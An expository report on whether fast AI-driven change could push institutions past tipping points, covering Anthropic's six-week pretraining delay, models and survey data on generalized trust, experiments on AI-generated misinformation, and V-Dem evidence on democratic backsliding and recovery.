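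Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy it, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. One reader of the post wondered whether Anthropic had simply reached a natural gap between training runs.

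The six-week delay will probably slow AI progress only slightly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks, although Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, as does its competitors' research.

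Anthropic has also said that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a legal waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days. The AI Futures Project estimated how far each measure would push back two milestones:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
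|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, from a model of a process that has not happened yet. They still suggest that pausing repeatedly achieves more than pausing once, and Ashwin and colleagues' equation shows why. When change proceeds at a speed of 1.2, the institution leaves its basin after about 5 units of time. A single pause of 2 units, taken after the first 3 units of change, extends that to about 10. If the same pause follows every 3 units of change, the institution never leaves its basin.

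Even the longest delay in the table is short compared with the time the European Union took to pass and apply its law. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more generations of models came between the start of self-improvement and the danger point, which Häggström thinks optimistic, the 14-day waits would add up to only twelve weeks. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland argues that many years are necessary and that the United States would need an agreement with China, because the US lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei rejects a complete stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

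A slowdown helps institutions only if they use the time. Vasconcelos and colleagues recommend slowing harmful change where possible and raising the capacity to adapt, for example through training, experiments and sharing what each institution learns. By that reasoning, a two-month delay might be very useful to a team halfway through replacing insecure software but no help to a legislature that has not begun to draft a bill.

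### What would reveal a critical speed

An institution that falls behind has not necessarily passed a tipping point. Suppose a complaints office can close 1,000 cases a year, and AI-written complaints raise the number it receives to 1,200. Its backlog grows by 200 cases a year. If new cases later fall to 800 a year, the backlog shrinks until it is gone. The office's critical speed is 1,000 new cases a year, but exceeding it does no permanent harm. The office would pass a tipping point only if the backlog damaged its ability to recover, perhaps by driving out the staff who know how to handle difficult cases.

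To find a speed of change that causes lasting breakdown, researchers would need many similar institutions that reached the same level of AI use, or faced the same AI-driven pressure, at different speeds. It would be good evidence of rate-induced tipping if tax offices that automated over three years kept working well, while similar offices that automated within six months broke down and stayed broken after the change had stopped. If both groups failed at the same level of automation, the level would be the problem. If the faster group caught up within a year or two, speed would have caused only temporary disruption. Random assignment of speeds would matter because better-run offices may choose to automate sooner. Battu's proposed experiment, in which groups reach the same level of AI assistance through different histories, could test this on a small scale if those histories differed in speed.

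Nobody has published such an estimate for AI, and making one would be hard for several reasons. AI progress and institutional adaptation have no common unit, so there is no way to say how many points of increase on Epoch's index a court can adapt to in a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that AI's capability in the skills used in AI research is becoming harder to track. New models also reach much of the world at about the same time, which leaves few comparable institutions facing slower change. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that researchers have rarely recorded both the changing conditions and the outcomes, and that they lack general statistical methods for fitting models to data when the models include abrupt transitions. Finally, the critical speed in Ashwin and colleagues' model depends on how far earlier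 shocks have pushed a system, so an estimate made in a calm year could be too high for a bad one.

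## Whether trust between strangers can collapse into a lasting low state

Trusting one another helps people cope with rapid change or a bad year. Generalized trust, the belief that most people, including strangers, can be trusted, is the most likely place to find a social threshold. People benefit from trusting strangers who are honest, and from being honest when others are willing to trust them, so high and low trust might each sustain themselves. If so, AI-made fakes and scams could wear trust down until a scandal or crisis tipped it into the low state.

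### Why high and low trust might both last

Suppose a trader gains 4 by cheating a customer but then loses future business worth 10q, where q is the share of people willing to deal with strangers. Honesty is therefore more profitable when q is above 0.4. Above that level, traders behave well, customers have good experiences, and more people become willing to deal with strangers. Below it, traders cheat and customers withdraw. If q starts at 0.5, it rises towards 1, but if a scandal cuts it to 0.35, it falls towards 0.

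AI could raise this threshold before anyone's trust changed. If fake identities let cheats win back 3 of the 10 units of business they would have lost, honesty pays only when q is above 0.57. A society with full trust could then survive a fall in trust of up to 43 percentage points, instead of 60.

In *Social Traps and the Problem of Trust* (2005), the political scientist Bo Rothstein calls a lasting state of low trust a social trap. Everyone would be better off if they all cooperated, but nobody has a reason to cooperate first, and people can't simply decide to trust one another again.

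Not every model of trust contains such a trap. Lim and Masuda (2023), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, study a game in which investors decide whether to trust, trustees decide whether to honour that trust, and everyone copies whoever is doing better. Whatever its starting level, trust dies out if trustworthy trustees get no reward and takes over if the reward is large enough. With a reward in between, trust settles at a middle level or keeps rising and falling. The game has no pair of lasting states because of a balancing feedback: a cheat gains more when more people trust, whereas in the trader example a cheat loses more. Whether trust has a threshold depends on which effect is larger, and that may differ between a village market and an anonymous website.

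### A network that falls apart

In 2008 banks almost stopped lending to one another within days, although the economy had the same workers and factories as the week before. da Gama Batista, Bouchaud and Challet (2014), in *Sudden Trust Collapse in Networked Societies*, built a model to show how trust could fail so quickly. Its members may be people, firms or banks, and each has a level of trustworthiness in the eyes of the others:

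trustworthiness = own qualities + support from partners − panic × latest fall

Support grows with the number of partners and with how trustworthy they are, up to a limit. The panic term applies only when a member's trustworthiness falls. If panic is 2, a member whose trustworthiness has just dropped by 1 loses a further 2, because the remaining partners treat the drop itself as bad news.

Trust in turn determines who stays connected. The computer repeatedly picks two members at random. With the model's confidence setting at 1, if the two are linked and equally trustworthy, their link breaks with probability 1/(1 + e^h), where h is the average trustworthiness of the whole network. That is 12% when h is 2, 50% when h is 0 and 88% when h is −2. A link is more likely to break if the two members differ in trustworthiness.

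For a wide range of settings, the model has two lasting states, a dense network with high trust and a sparse one with low trust. Networks of up to about 100 members sometimes switch between them by chance, collapsing abruptly but recovering slowly and steadily. The probability of a switch shrinks exponentially as the network grows. For example, if the yearly chance of collapse were e^(−N/20) for a network of N members, it would be 0.7% for 100 members and about 2 in 10 sextillion for 1,000.

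A country of millions would therefore not lose its trust through chance alone, but a change in conditions that everyone shares could still cause a collapse. When da Gama Batista and colleagues gradually lowered every member's own qualities, the network fell apart at about −1 on their scale. When they raised those qualities again, it reconnected only at about 0. This gap between the points of collapse and recovery is called hysteresis. The shared condition acts as the slow driver in the accumulative hypothesis.

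The exponential rarity of collapse in large groups also depends on accidents happening to different people independently. A fake video that reaches half a country in an afternoon affects millions of people at once, so it could cause a collapse that millions of separate disappointments would not. Small groups are at risk even if accidents are independent, and the banks that lend to one another are a fairly small group. Nobody has fitted the model to data, and its creators doubt that a single number can capture trustworthiness.

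### Trust in institutions follows other rules

People's trust in a government or a newspaper can change while their trust in strangers stays the same. *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (Lai, Liang and Huang, 2026) models trust in public services that use AI, such as welfare offices that let software allocate benefits. In the model, people's trust depends on their initial views, the views of those around them and controversies about the service. One controversy makes others more likely because journalists and the public start looking for them.

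The outcome depends mainly on two numbers, the share of past controversy that people still remember at each step and the amount of new controversy that each unit of existing controversy creates. If these are 0.5 and 0.4, controversy shrinks by about 10% a step, and roughly a third of a scandal's effect remains after ten steps. If they are 0.5 and 0.6, it grows by about 10% a step and is 2.6 times as large after ten. The size of a scandal doesn't affect whether controversy grows or shrinks over time, so a shock alone never moves the system from one pattern to the other. Only a change in the system's structure can do that, such as media keeping old scandals in view for longer.

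People's initial level of trust does not affect which side of the boundary a system is on. A service that nearly everyone trusts may be one structural change away from a runaway scandal, while one that people consistently distrust may be quite stable. Dividing the population into echo chambers made the groups settle at different levels of trust but barely moved the boundary at the settings Lai and colleagues tested.

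Their conclusion about shocks follows from their choice of a linear equation, which cannot have two stable states. They acknowledge that real trust probably has tipping points and hysteresis, which the model omits. In the network model, by contrast, a shock that broke enough links at once could move a country from the high-trust state to the low-trust one. We can't tell from the models which is right, because neither has been compared with a real loss of trust.

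American surveys show how far trust in government and trust in strangers can diverge. The share of Americans who trusted the federal government fell from 77% in 1964 to 53% in 1972 and 36% in 1974, according to figures collected by Pew Research Center (2025). The Washington Examiner's *Public trust in the government at one of its lowest points* (2026) reports that it was 17% in 2025. Trust in strangers was still around or above 40% for much of the 1970s and 1980s. People who trust strangers are twice as likely as others to trust the government (22% against 11%), but researchers disagree about whether a fall in one kind of trust lowers the other.

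### Five decades of surveys

Since 1972 the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether most people can be trusted or whether "you can't be too careful" in dealing with them. Silver, Keeter and colleagues (2025) report in *Americans' Trust in One Another* that the trusting share fell from 46% in 1972 to 34% in 2018. The decline averaged about a quarter of a percentage point a year, with no sudden collapse.

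Well-Being in America's *The Long Retreat of Trust*, an anonymous analysis of the data, puts the trusting share in the next surveys at 26% in 2022 and 25% in 2024. The fall of eight points in four years, after twelve points in the previous 46, may reflect a change in method rather than tipping. The survey had moved from mostly face-to-face interviews towards online ones, which can change people's answers, and Pew's 2023–24 poll of almost 37,000 people again found 34%. Generative AI can hardly explain the drop, since ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022.

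The question's wording affects the results even more than the method of interview. When the alternative is that most people *cannot* be trusted, 55% of Americans choose trust, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology*. That figure was 52% in 2018, so this version of the question shows no recent decline. Pew also asked the same 4,451 people in March 2020 and February 2025 whether most people can be trusted. Over those five years, which included most of the pandemic, 14% gained trust, 11% lost it, and 73% gave the same answer.

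Sønderskov and Dinesen (2014), in *Danish Exceptionalism*, found that trust in Denmark instead rose from 47% in 1979 to 79% in 2009, excluding people who answered "don't know". They attribute the rise to better education, better state institutions and the replacement of older generations by more trusting ones. Trust rose even though economic inequality, which earlier research had linked to distrust, grew over the same period.

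| Country and question | Earlier | Later | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, "can't be too careful" | 46% (1972) | 34% (2018) | Slow fall |
| United States, "cannot be trusted" | 52% (2018) | 55% (2025) | Little change |
| Denmark, "can't be too careful" | 47% (1979) | 79% (2009) | Steady rise |
| Indonesia, "cannot be trusted" | 41% (2024) | 53% (2025) | Sharp rise between two polls |

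Denmark and the United States had about the same level of trust around 1980 and then moved apart, as two societies on either side of a threshold would. But their schools, institutions and politics also developed differently, so trust in each country may have followed local conditions without any threshold. The only change in the table fast enough to resemble a jump is Indonesia's, from Pew Research Center's *Where most people trust others and where they don’t around the world* (2025). It is based on two polls, and trust rose rather than fell.

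The figures for countries with very low trust are snapshots. The World Economic Forum's *Do you trust other people?* (2016) gives 4% for Colombia, 7% for Brazil and 12% for Turkey on the "careful" question. In 2025 Turkey scored only 14% on the "cannot be trusted" question, which produces much higher figures in the United States. These numbers suggest that low trust lasts, but they can't show whether trust in Turkey or Colombia was ever high. Countries also spread across a range rather than dividing neatly into a trusting group and a distrustful one. Our World in Data's *When asked if most people can be trusted, responses vary significantly* puts the Nordic countries above 60%, France and Italy at about 26%, and Colombia and Peru at about 5%. Thresholds could still exist within this range if they differ between countries, as they do between the lakes that tip at different levels of pollution.

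The American decline also appears too small to have made people much less willing to cooperate in an emergency. In a 2025 survey that Silver and colleagues describe, 78% of people who trust strangers said they would save water or electricity if officials asked, compared with 64% of those who do not. If trust itself causes that gap, the fall in trust from 46% to 34% lowered the national share willing to save from 70.4% to 68.8%. Even a fall in trust to Colombia's 4% would leave that share at about 65%. However, people may act differently in a crisis from how they say they would in a survey, and someone who would save water may stop if they see that their neighbours are not doing so.

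### Distrust that outlives its cause

*The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), by Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, provides the best-known evidence that distrust can last for generations. Nunn and Wantchekon combined historical records of slave exports with surveys from 2005. More than a century after the slave trade ended, people whose ethnic groups had lost more members to it trusted their relatives, neighbours and local governments less. In many places people had sold or tricked their own neighbours into slavery, so distrust had once been sensible. Nunn and Wantchekon concluded that norms passed down within families explained more of the effect than the weaker institutions the trade left behind.

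This resembles hysteresis because the cause is gone and the distrust remains. But it could also be a very slow recovery, and the study measured trust in people and institutions that respondents knew, so it doesn't directly measure trust in strangers. Studies of migrants give mixed results on how long such attitudes last. Sønderskov and Dinesen cite research in which Americans' trust still reflected the country their grandparents had left, and other research in which immigrants in Western Europe adjusted markedly to their new country.

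Trust can rise. Since 2020 it has increased by 13 points in Germany and 12 in Sweden, although it has fallen by 6 in France. But Germany, Sweden and Denmark all started from moderate or high levels. A rise from 5% to 50% in one country would be much better evidence that a country can recover from low trust, but none of these surveys shows one.

Slow generational change may also hide a new fall in trust among young adults. Each recent American generation has been less trusting than the one before, and people tend to keep the level of trust they form when young. Suppose that from now on only 20% of new adults trusted strangers, instead of 34%, and that one adult in 60 were replaced each year. After ten years, a sixth of adults would belong to the less trusting group, but the national figure would have fallen by only about 2 points, which is less than the margin of error of an ordinary poll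 of 1,000 people.

### What AI does to trust in experiments

In early 2025, Campante, Durante and colleagues ran the largest recent experiment with readers of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. As they report in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), they gave 17,199 readers one of two quizzes. Some readers had to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and the others had to say where pictures were taken. Readers got 28% of answers right on the AI quiz and 88% on the other.

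In a study by Campante and colleagues, readers who took the AI quiz became more concerned about misinformation, by 0.31 standard deviations, and their trust in news outlets and social media fell by 0.05. A standard deviation measures how much people's answers normally vary, and a fall of 0.05 moves a typical reader from the middle of the group to about the 48th percentile. An abstract of the study gives the fall as 0.1, which would be the 46th percentile.

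Yet the same readers visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often over the next three days, and five months later about a third fewer had cancelled their subscriptions. Campante and colleagues explain that a reliable newspaper becomes more valuable when other sources become less reliable, even if people also trust the newspaper slightly less. This balancing feedback could keep a loss of trust in online content from spreading, but it may be weaker among the general public, since 94% of the participants already subscribed to the paper. In February 2026, a survey of a different sample found no effect on concern about misinformation, which suggests that the alarm fades within a year.

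Warnings about AI can also make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. *Echoes of Doubt* reports an experiment on 897 Canadian adults that used videos showing how AI tools can produce political disinformation or art. The videos made people more likely to call news stories false but no better at telling false stories from true ones. In the trader example, this is like buyers avoiding honest sellers as well as cheats.

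With written messages, the effect depends on whether readers know that AI was involved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people in which admitting to using AI lowered trust, even among those who already suspected it. It also cites evidence that readers trust AI-written content less when they believe they are seeing a mix of AI and human writing, which is now normal online.

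AI can raise trust when readers do not know it was used. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to write about political questions with and without AI. Readers who did not know which texts were AI-assisted rated those texts 23 points more informative on a 100-point scale, and their writers 8 points more confident. In a further test with 8,798 readers, people trusted AI-assisted writers more when the AI had distorted their texts more.

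AI writing could still harm trust in the long run. It helped hesitant writers most, so writers using AI differed less in how confident they seemed. If careful and careless people sound equally sure, readers lose one of the clues they use to decide whom to believe. Röttger and colleagues did not test whether readers who learn this become warier of everyone.

Politicians can exploit the same uncertainty. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno showed more than 15,000 Americans reports of real political scandals, followed by responses the researchers had invented for the politicians. Falsely calling a report misinformation won politicians more support than apologising or keeping silent. This tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and it did not lower people's general trust in the media. It may work better against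 video as fake videos improve.

### From small effects to a national shift

These experiments measured trust in a news outlet, a writer or a politician, not whether AI makes people think worse of strangers in general. The history of American trust in government shows that trust of this kind can collapse without generalized trust collapsing too. AI can also improve some of the beliefs people act on, as when a chatbot argues someone out of a conspiracy theory.

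How long each effect lasts matters as much as its size. If every encounter with fakes lowered trust by 0.05 standard deviations and the effect never faded, 20 encounters would lower it by a full standard deviation. If half the effect faded before the next encounter, the total drop would never exceed 0.1 standard deviations. The German experiment tested one quiz, so it can't show which case is closer to the truth.

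Experiments that assign individuals to different groups also miss the feedback that would create a threshold. Suppose ten people lose their trust in strangers because of AI and become less helpful or honest, which leads five others to lose theirs, and the loss keeps spreading in that proportion. The total loss is then twice the direct one. If every ten people instead lead ten or more others to lose trust, the decline continues even if AI has no further effect. An experiment on scattered individuals would find the same direct effect in both cases. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to expose some whole communities, such as towns or online forums, to more synthetic media than others, follow people's trust in strangers for years, and see whether it recovers once the exposure stops.

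## What democratic backsliding shows about gradual and sudden institutional decline

Surveys have recorded few large falls in trust and no clear recovery from a very low level. By contrast, researchers have scored political institutions across the world back to 1900 and earlier, and democracies have declined, collapsed and recovered many times since then. Democratic backsliding, a decline in the quality of democratic institutions that is usually led by elected governments, is therefore the best-measured case of institutions losing strength. Most of it happened without AI, so it can be used to test the mechanism in the accumulative hypothesis but provides little evidence about AI's part in it.

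### How V-Dem measures decline

V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of experts to rate features of each country's politics, such as how far the government censors the media. It combines the ratings into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers fair elections and the freedoms of speech and association they depend on. The Liberal Democracy Index adds equal civil liberties and the power of courts and legislatures to restrain the government.

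V-Dem starts an episode of decline in a year when a country's electoral index falls by at least 0.01, but counts the episode only if the total fall reaches 0.1. In *How democracies prevail*, Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021) end an episode when the index stops falling for about five years, rises by 0.03 in one year, or rises by 0.1 over five years. A country that loses 0.02 a year takes five years to qualify, and V-Dem then dates the episode from the first year. A country that loses 0.009 a year never qualifies, even after losing 0.18 in two decades. Researchers chose the 0.1 cutoff to exclude noise, so reaching it does not mean that a country has passed a tipping point.

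According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), democracy was declining in 44 countries and improving in 18 at the end of 2025. Those 44 countries hold 41% of the world's population. The number of countries in decline rose from 12 in 2005 to a peak of 50 in 2021. The drop since then is not all due to recovery, because some declines, including those in Russia and Turkey, ended when a stable autocracy had replaced the old system.

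### Slow erosion and sudden breaks

In *Walking the Talk*, Juraj Medzihorsky and Staffan Lindberg note that most democratic declines in the twentieth century began with a military coup, a foreign intervention or a leader's unconstitutional seizure of power. Today elected parties usually cause them. Nord and Lindberg (2025), drawing on the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, describe leaders who maintain an appearance of legality while gradually concentrating power in one party or person. These leaders usually attack the media and civil society first.

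The liberal index shows how much the speed varies:

| Country | Period | Total fall | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 2008–2025 | 0.31 | 0.018 |
| Serbia | 2009–2025 | 0.31 | 0.020 |
| Hungary | 2009–2025 | 0.45 | 0.028 |
| United States | 2023–2025 | 0.22 | 0.109 |

The American score fell by 0.18 in 2025, which accounts for most of its total decline. Only six countries have had a larger one-year drop since 2000, five of them after military coups and one after a president's own seizure of power. Nord, Altman and colleagues attribute the American drop to a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. They rescore the quality of elections only in election years, so the 2025 figure still uses their assessment of the 2024 vote. V-Dem's steering committee says the vast majority of countries stayed roughly stable in 2025.

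Even a fall this fast does not show that a country has passed a tipping point, because the index might rise just as fast under a different government.

Mali comes closer to the accumulative pattern. It held elections for twenty years, and observers called it a model for Africa. Boese and colleagues write that corruption, an overly powerful presidency and weak parties had weakened its institutions over that time, and that a rebellion had revived in the north. A coup in March 2012 ended democracy and surprised many people who studied the country. But this diagnosis came after the coup, and many democracies with corruption and weak parties have not collapsed. Mali also returned to democracy within a few years, before two more coups in 2020 and 2021.

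### Whether there is a point of no return

Boese and colleagues distinguish onset resilience, a democracy's ability to avoid a substantial decline, from breakdown resilience, its ability to remain a democracy once a decline has begun. They count a breakdown if the country becomes a closed autocracy, which has no multiparty elections for its government. They also count one if it becomes an electoral autocracy, which holds such elections but not fairly, and stays one for at least one election or five years.

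A democracy is unlikely to begin declining in any one year, but the risk accumulates over decades. Between 1900 and 2019, democracies that were not already in decline began an episode of decline in about 2% of years. The yearly rate rose from 1.7% before 1993 to 2.7% afterwards. If every democracy faced the same constant risk, 40% would begin to decline within thirty years at the earlier rate and 56% at the later one.

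Surviving a decline is much harder. Of the 84 episodes that had finished by the end of 2019, only 19 (23%) ended without a breakdown. Another 12 were still under way, but even if all 12 democracies survived, the share would rise only to 32%. The newest figures look similar. Of the 44 countries now in decline, 28 began as democracies, and 15 of those have broken down.

These numbers make backsliding look harder to reverse than it is, because researchers count an episode only once a democracy has lost 0.1. Suppose 100 democracies begin to slip and 60 recover before they lose that much. Only the other 40 count as episodes. If 31 of them break down, the recorded failure rate is 78%, although only 31% of the democracies that began to slip have failed. Kaufman (2025) makes the related point that studies of democratic collapse leave out a much larger number of backsliding episodes that stop short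 of it.

The line between democracy and autocracy is also a matter of classification, so a country that crosses it may have changed very little that year. V-Dem cannot confidently place 21 countries on either side of the line, so the number of democracies in 2025 could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

Better evidence of a threshold would be two groups of countries, one democratic and one autocratic, with few in between. *The Cultural Evolution of Democracy* (2011) found something like this in an older dataset. Countries had changed their institutions 860 times but had moved between autocracy and democracy only 122 times. Most changes happened among clearly autocratic or clearly democratic systems. The middle looks more crowded today, with 63% of countries falling between closed autocracy and liberal democracy. V-Dem counts 57 of these as electoral autocracies and 56 as electoral democracies. The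 two datasets measure democracy differently, so this doesn't prove that the gap has closed, but it weakens the case for two well-separated groups.

Feedback in both directions is easier to find. A leader who controls the courts meets less resistance to further weakening democracy, and Boese and colleagues found that democracies with stronger judicial restraints on the government were better at both avoiding decline and surviving it. Wealth was associated only with avoiding decline, and democratic neighbours only with surviving it. These are correlations, so the judicial restraints may not be the cause. A government that intends to stay within the law may also be less likely to interfere with judges.

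Concentrated power can also provoke a backlash. *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery*, by Chong and Gradstein, includes this balancing feedback in its explanation of why backsliding often reverses. The paper also finds that autocracies appear more durable than democracies, but that this difference largely disappears after accounting for historical composition. If autocracy were a much deeper basin than democracy, the difference should have remained.

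### How often democracies come back

A democratic breakdown is a point of no return only if democracy seldom follows it. Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, studied reversals, in which a substantial decline in democracy is followed by a substantial improvement that begins within five years of the decline's end. They treat the improvement as a reaction to the decline. A reversal can restore the earlier level of democracy, exceed it or stop well below it.

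The working paper includes 44 declines that began in democracies and were later reversed. In 39 of them, democracy broke down before the reversal began, and almost all the countries became democracies again. Reversals tended to start quickly, on average about five years after the decline began.

With another year of data, Nord (2025) counts 102 reversals among 198 episodes of decline from 1900 to 2023, or 52%. The published article's abstract gives a share of 73% for the last thirty years and reports that 90% of reversals restored or improved the earlier level of democracy. The corresponding figures in the working paper were 48%, 70% and 93%.

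These shares include declines that began in autocracies, and some of those countries recovered only to their earlier level of autocracy. Nord and Lindberg's figures are more relevant here because they cover only declines in democracies. Since 1994, more than 80% of the episodes that have ended led to a breakdown of democracy, but democracy returned soon after 54% of those breakdowns.

Countries that regain democracy now rarely keep it for long. In *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (2025), Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr examined countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back. Before 1994, more than 80% of these recoveries held their level of democracy for at least five years. Since then only two have, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries were undemocratic again by the sixth year. In Zambia, for example, the opposition won the 2021 election and restored democracy by 2022, but the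 new government then restricted speech and the media, and V-Dem classed the country as an electoral autocracy again in 2025.

Bianchi and colleagues give three reasons. Loyalists of the old government keep their posts, new leaders find its extra powers useful, and polarisation and foreign propaganda have made conditions worse. They also warn that each authoritarian episode may lower the chance of recovering from the next. That would be a loss of ecological resilience similar to the one in the accumulative hypothesis, but their evidence does not establish it. Fragile countries have more episodes and also recover less well, so a comparison between countries would show the same pattern even if no country were getting weaker. The earlier recoveries were also different in kind. For example, the Netherlands returned to democracy after the German occupation ended, which removed an outside cause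 and left fewer loyalists in office.

Short recoveries could be flickering between two stable states, but a system with one mediocre stable state would also move up and down as governments changed. Researchers could distinguish the two cases by checking whether countries spend much time at intermediate democracy scores or jump past them.

### Hungary, Poland and South Korea

Hungary was a liberal democracy when Viktor Orbán and his party Fidesz won power in 2010. The government gradually removed checks on itself, interfered with elections and restricted the press. By 2018 V-Dem classed the country as an electoral autocracy. Democracy had eroded slowly until it broke down, without a coup or any other single event that would explain it. Protests grew and the opposition organised before the election of April 2026, but V-Dem's scores stop at the end of 2025, before the election could affect them.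 A change of government counts as a reversal only if the electoral index then rises by at least 0.1. Governments in electoral autocracies can still lose elections, as happened in Zambia and Mauritius.

Poland began to reverse its democratic decline before its institutions collapsed. The Law and Justice party weakened the courts and the public media after 2015, and a coalition led by Donald Tusk defeated it in 2023. Poland's score on the liberal index has since risen by 0.23 from its 2022 level but remains below its 2015 level. Bianchi and colleagues describe two obstacles to further recovery. Judges whom the old government had installed on the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed media reform, and President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, vetoed bills to reform the tribunal.

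In Poland, part of the damage remained after the government that caused it lost power. This looks like hysteresis but may only be slow recovery. Judges and presidents serve fixed terms, and if Poland's score rises as those terms end, the country was not stuck in a second stable state. Replacing the judges early would speed up recovery, but a government that breaks the rules to do it weakens the respect for law it wants to restore.

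South Korea faced a sudden shock when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024. Parliament voted to lift it within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. V-Dem downgraded the country to an electoral democracy for 2024, but its score rose in 2025 and V-Dem classified it as a liberal democracy again.

South Korea is a useful counterexample to the accumulative account, on which a weakened democracy should be easier to push into collapse. V-Dem records two episodes of decline there, one from 2008 to 2016 and another that ended in 2023, yet South Korea's democracy survived a direct attack by the country's own president. It may still have been far from collapse. The opposition also held a majority in parliament, and Nord and Lindberg find that legislatures can usually do very little once a decline has begun.

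### Whether the global decline is real

All these scores depend on experts' judgement. Little and Meng (2024), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, looked instead at facts that need less judgement, such as how often governing parties lose elections, and found little sign of global decline over the previous decade. They suggest that the expert scores may show more decline because experts who keep hearing that democracy is in trouble have become harsher, or because leaders have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in such facts.

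The second explanation resembles the accumulative hypothesis, in which hidden weakening occurs while the visible statistics stay healthy. But the statistics would also look healthy if nothing were wrong, so this explanation needs separate evidence of damage. Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries, responded in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that its wider range of indicators, including civil liberties, had shown gradual decline for 17 years. V-Dem's researchers replied that the answer depends heavily on how one defines democracy.

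Some of V-Dem's own researchers also tested the charge that the experts' scores were biased. In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used easily observed facts to predict those scores. They still found a decline, but it began later and was milder than some of the original indices suggested.

The dispute matters more for the world average than for the worst cases. The average country's liberal score has fallen by about 0.04, or 10%, from its 2012 peak of 0.41. If experts everywhere had become harsher by 0.04, that would explain the whole fall in the average but less than a tenth of Hungary's. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), a response to their critics, Little and Meng say all sides agree that at least some countries are backsliding.

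### How far this bears on AI

Generative AI cannot have started the present wave of democratic backsliding. Declining countries began to outnumber improving ones in 2012, and the number of declining countries peaked in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. Older forms of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on social media, could have contributed, but the scores do not isolate their effect.

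AI could still reduce the labor that the usual methods of backsliding require. Media censorship has worsened in 32 of the 44 declining countries and repression of civil society in 30. Both take many people to read, watch and report, and software can do some of that work. V-Dem's ratings don't measure how much of it software already does, because a country's censorship score falls by the same amount whether clerks or programs remove the articles.

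The experiments described earlier show that chatbots can change political beliefs and that politicians can gain by dismissing true reports as fake. In an election, both the government and the opposition can use persuasive AI, although a government that controls the media can limit who hears the opposition. Suspicion can also disrupt a vote, as in Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election after accusations of Russian interference and voters had to vote again in 2025. Convincing fake accounts and machine-written messages could make such accusations more common and harder to settle.

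The most serious argument is that AI could make democratic backsliding harder to reverse. Nord and Lindberg find that democracies have often recovered through mass mobilisation, a united opposition, independent courts and pressure from abroad. Each of these works only if enough people inside the state cooperate with it or refuse to cooperate with the ruler. Officials have to count the votes honestly, and police have to obey the winner. South Korea's Constitutional Court said that parliament had been able to act quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. According to the account of gradual disempowerment, a ruler with automated surveillance and policing would need fewer people who might refuse.

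This is a conjecture that none of the reversal studies tests. Every government still depends on human officials and guards, who can turn on its leader. AI might also help opponents organise or expose fraud.

Whether AI could make autocracy permanent depends on how much it lowers the chance of reversal. If new autocracies had a 10% chance of reversal each year, 35% would survive ten years. If AI halved that yearly chance, 60% would survive ten years, but only 8% would survive fifty. Autocracies would last longer, but the irrecoverable loss that the accumulative hypothesis describes would require a chance of reversal close to zero.

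The conjecture would gain support if reversals were rarer in autocracies that automate their policing than in similar ones that do not. But rulers who expect a revolt have the most reason to buy surveillance, so the comparison could make the technology look useless even where it works, because the regimes that bought it were already the most likely to fall.

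## Whether modern societies recover from severe shocks

Democracies often return after they break down, but a country can lose its democracy while its farms, hospitals and factories keep running. The accumulative hypothesis predicts a much wider failure, from which society cannot recover. The nearest modern tests are wars and financial crises. Whether countries recover from these depends partly on how recovery is defined, because a country's output can return to its old level but never reach what it would have been without the shock.

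### Bombed cities and districts

In World War II, American bombers attacked 66 Japanese cities, destroyed almost half their buildings and killed about 300,000 people. In *Bones, Bombs and Break Points*, Davis and Weinstein (2001) tracked the population shares of 300 Japanese cities to estimate ρ, the fraction of a shock that remains after a given time. A city that loses a fifth of its share never regains any of it if ρ is 1, and regains all of it if ρ is 0. To isolate the effect of the bombing, they used only the part of each city's wartime growth or decline that its deaths and destroyed buildings could explain.

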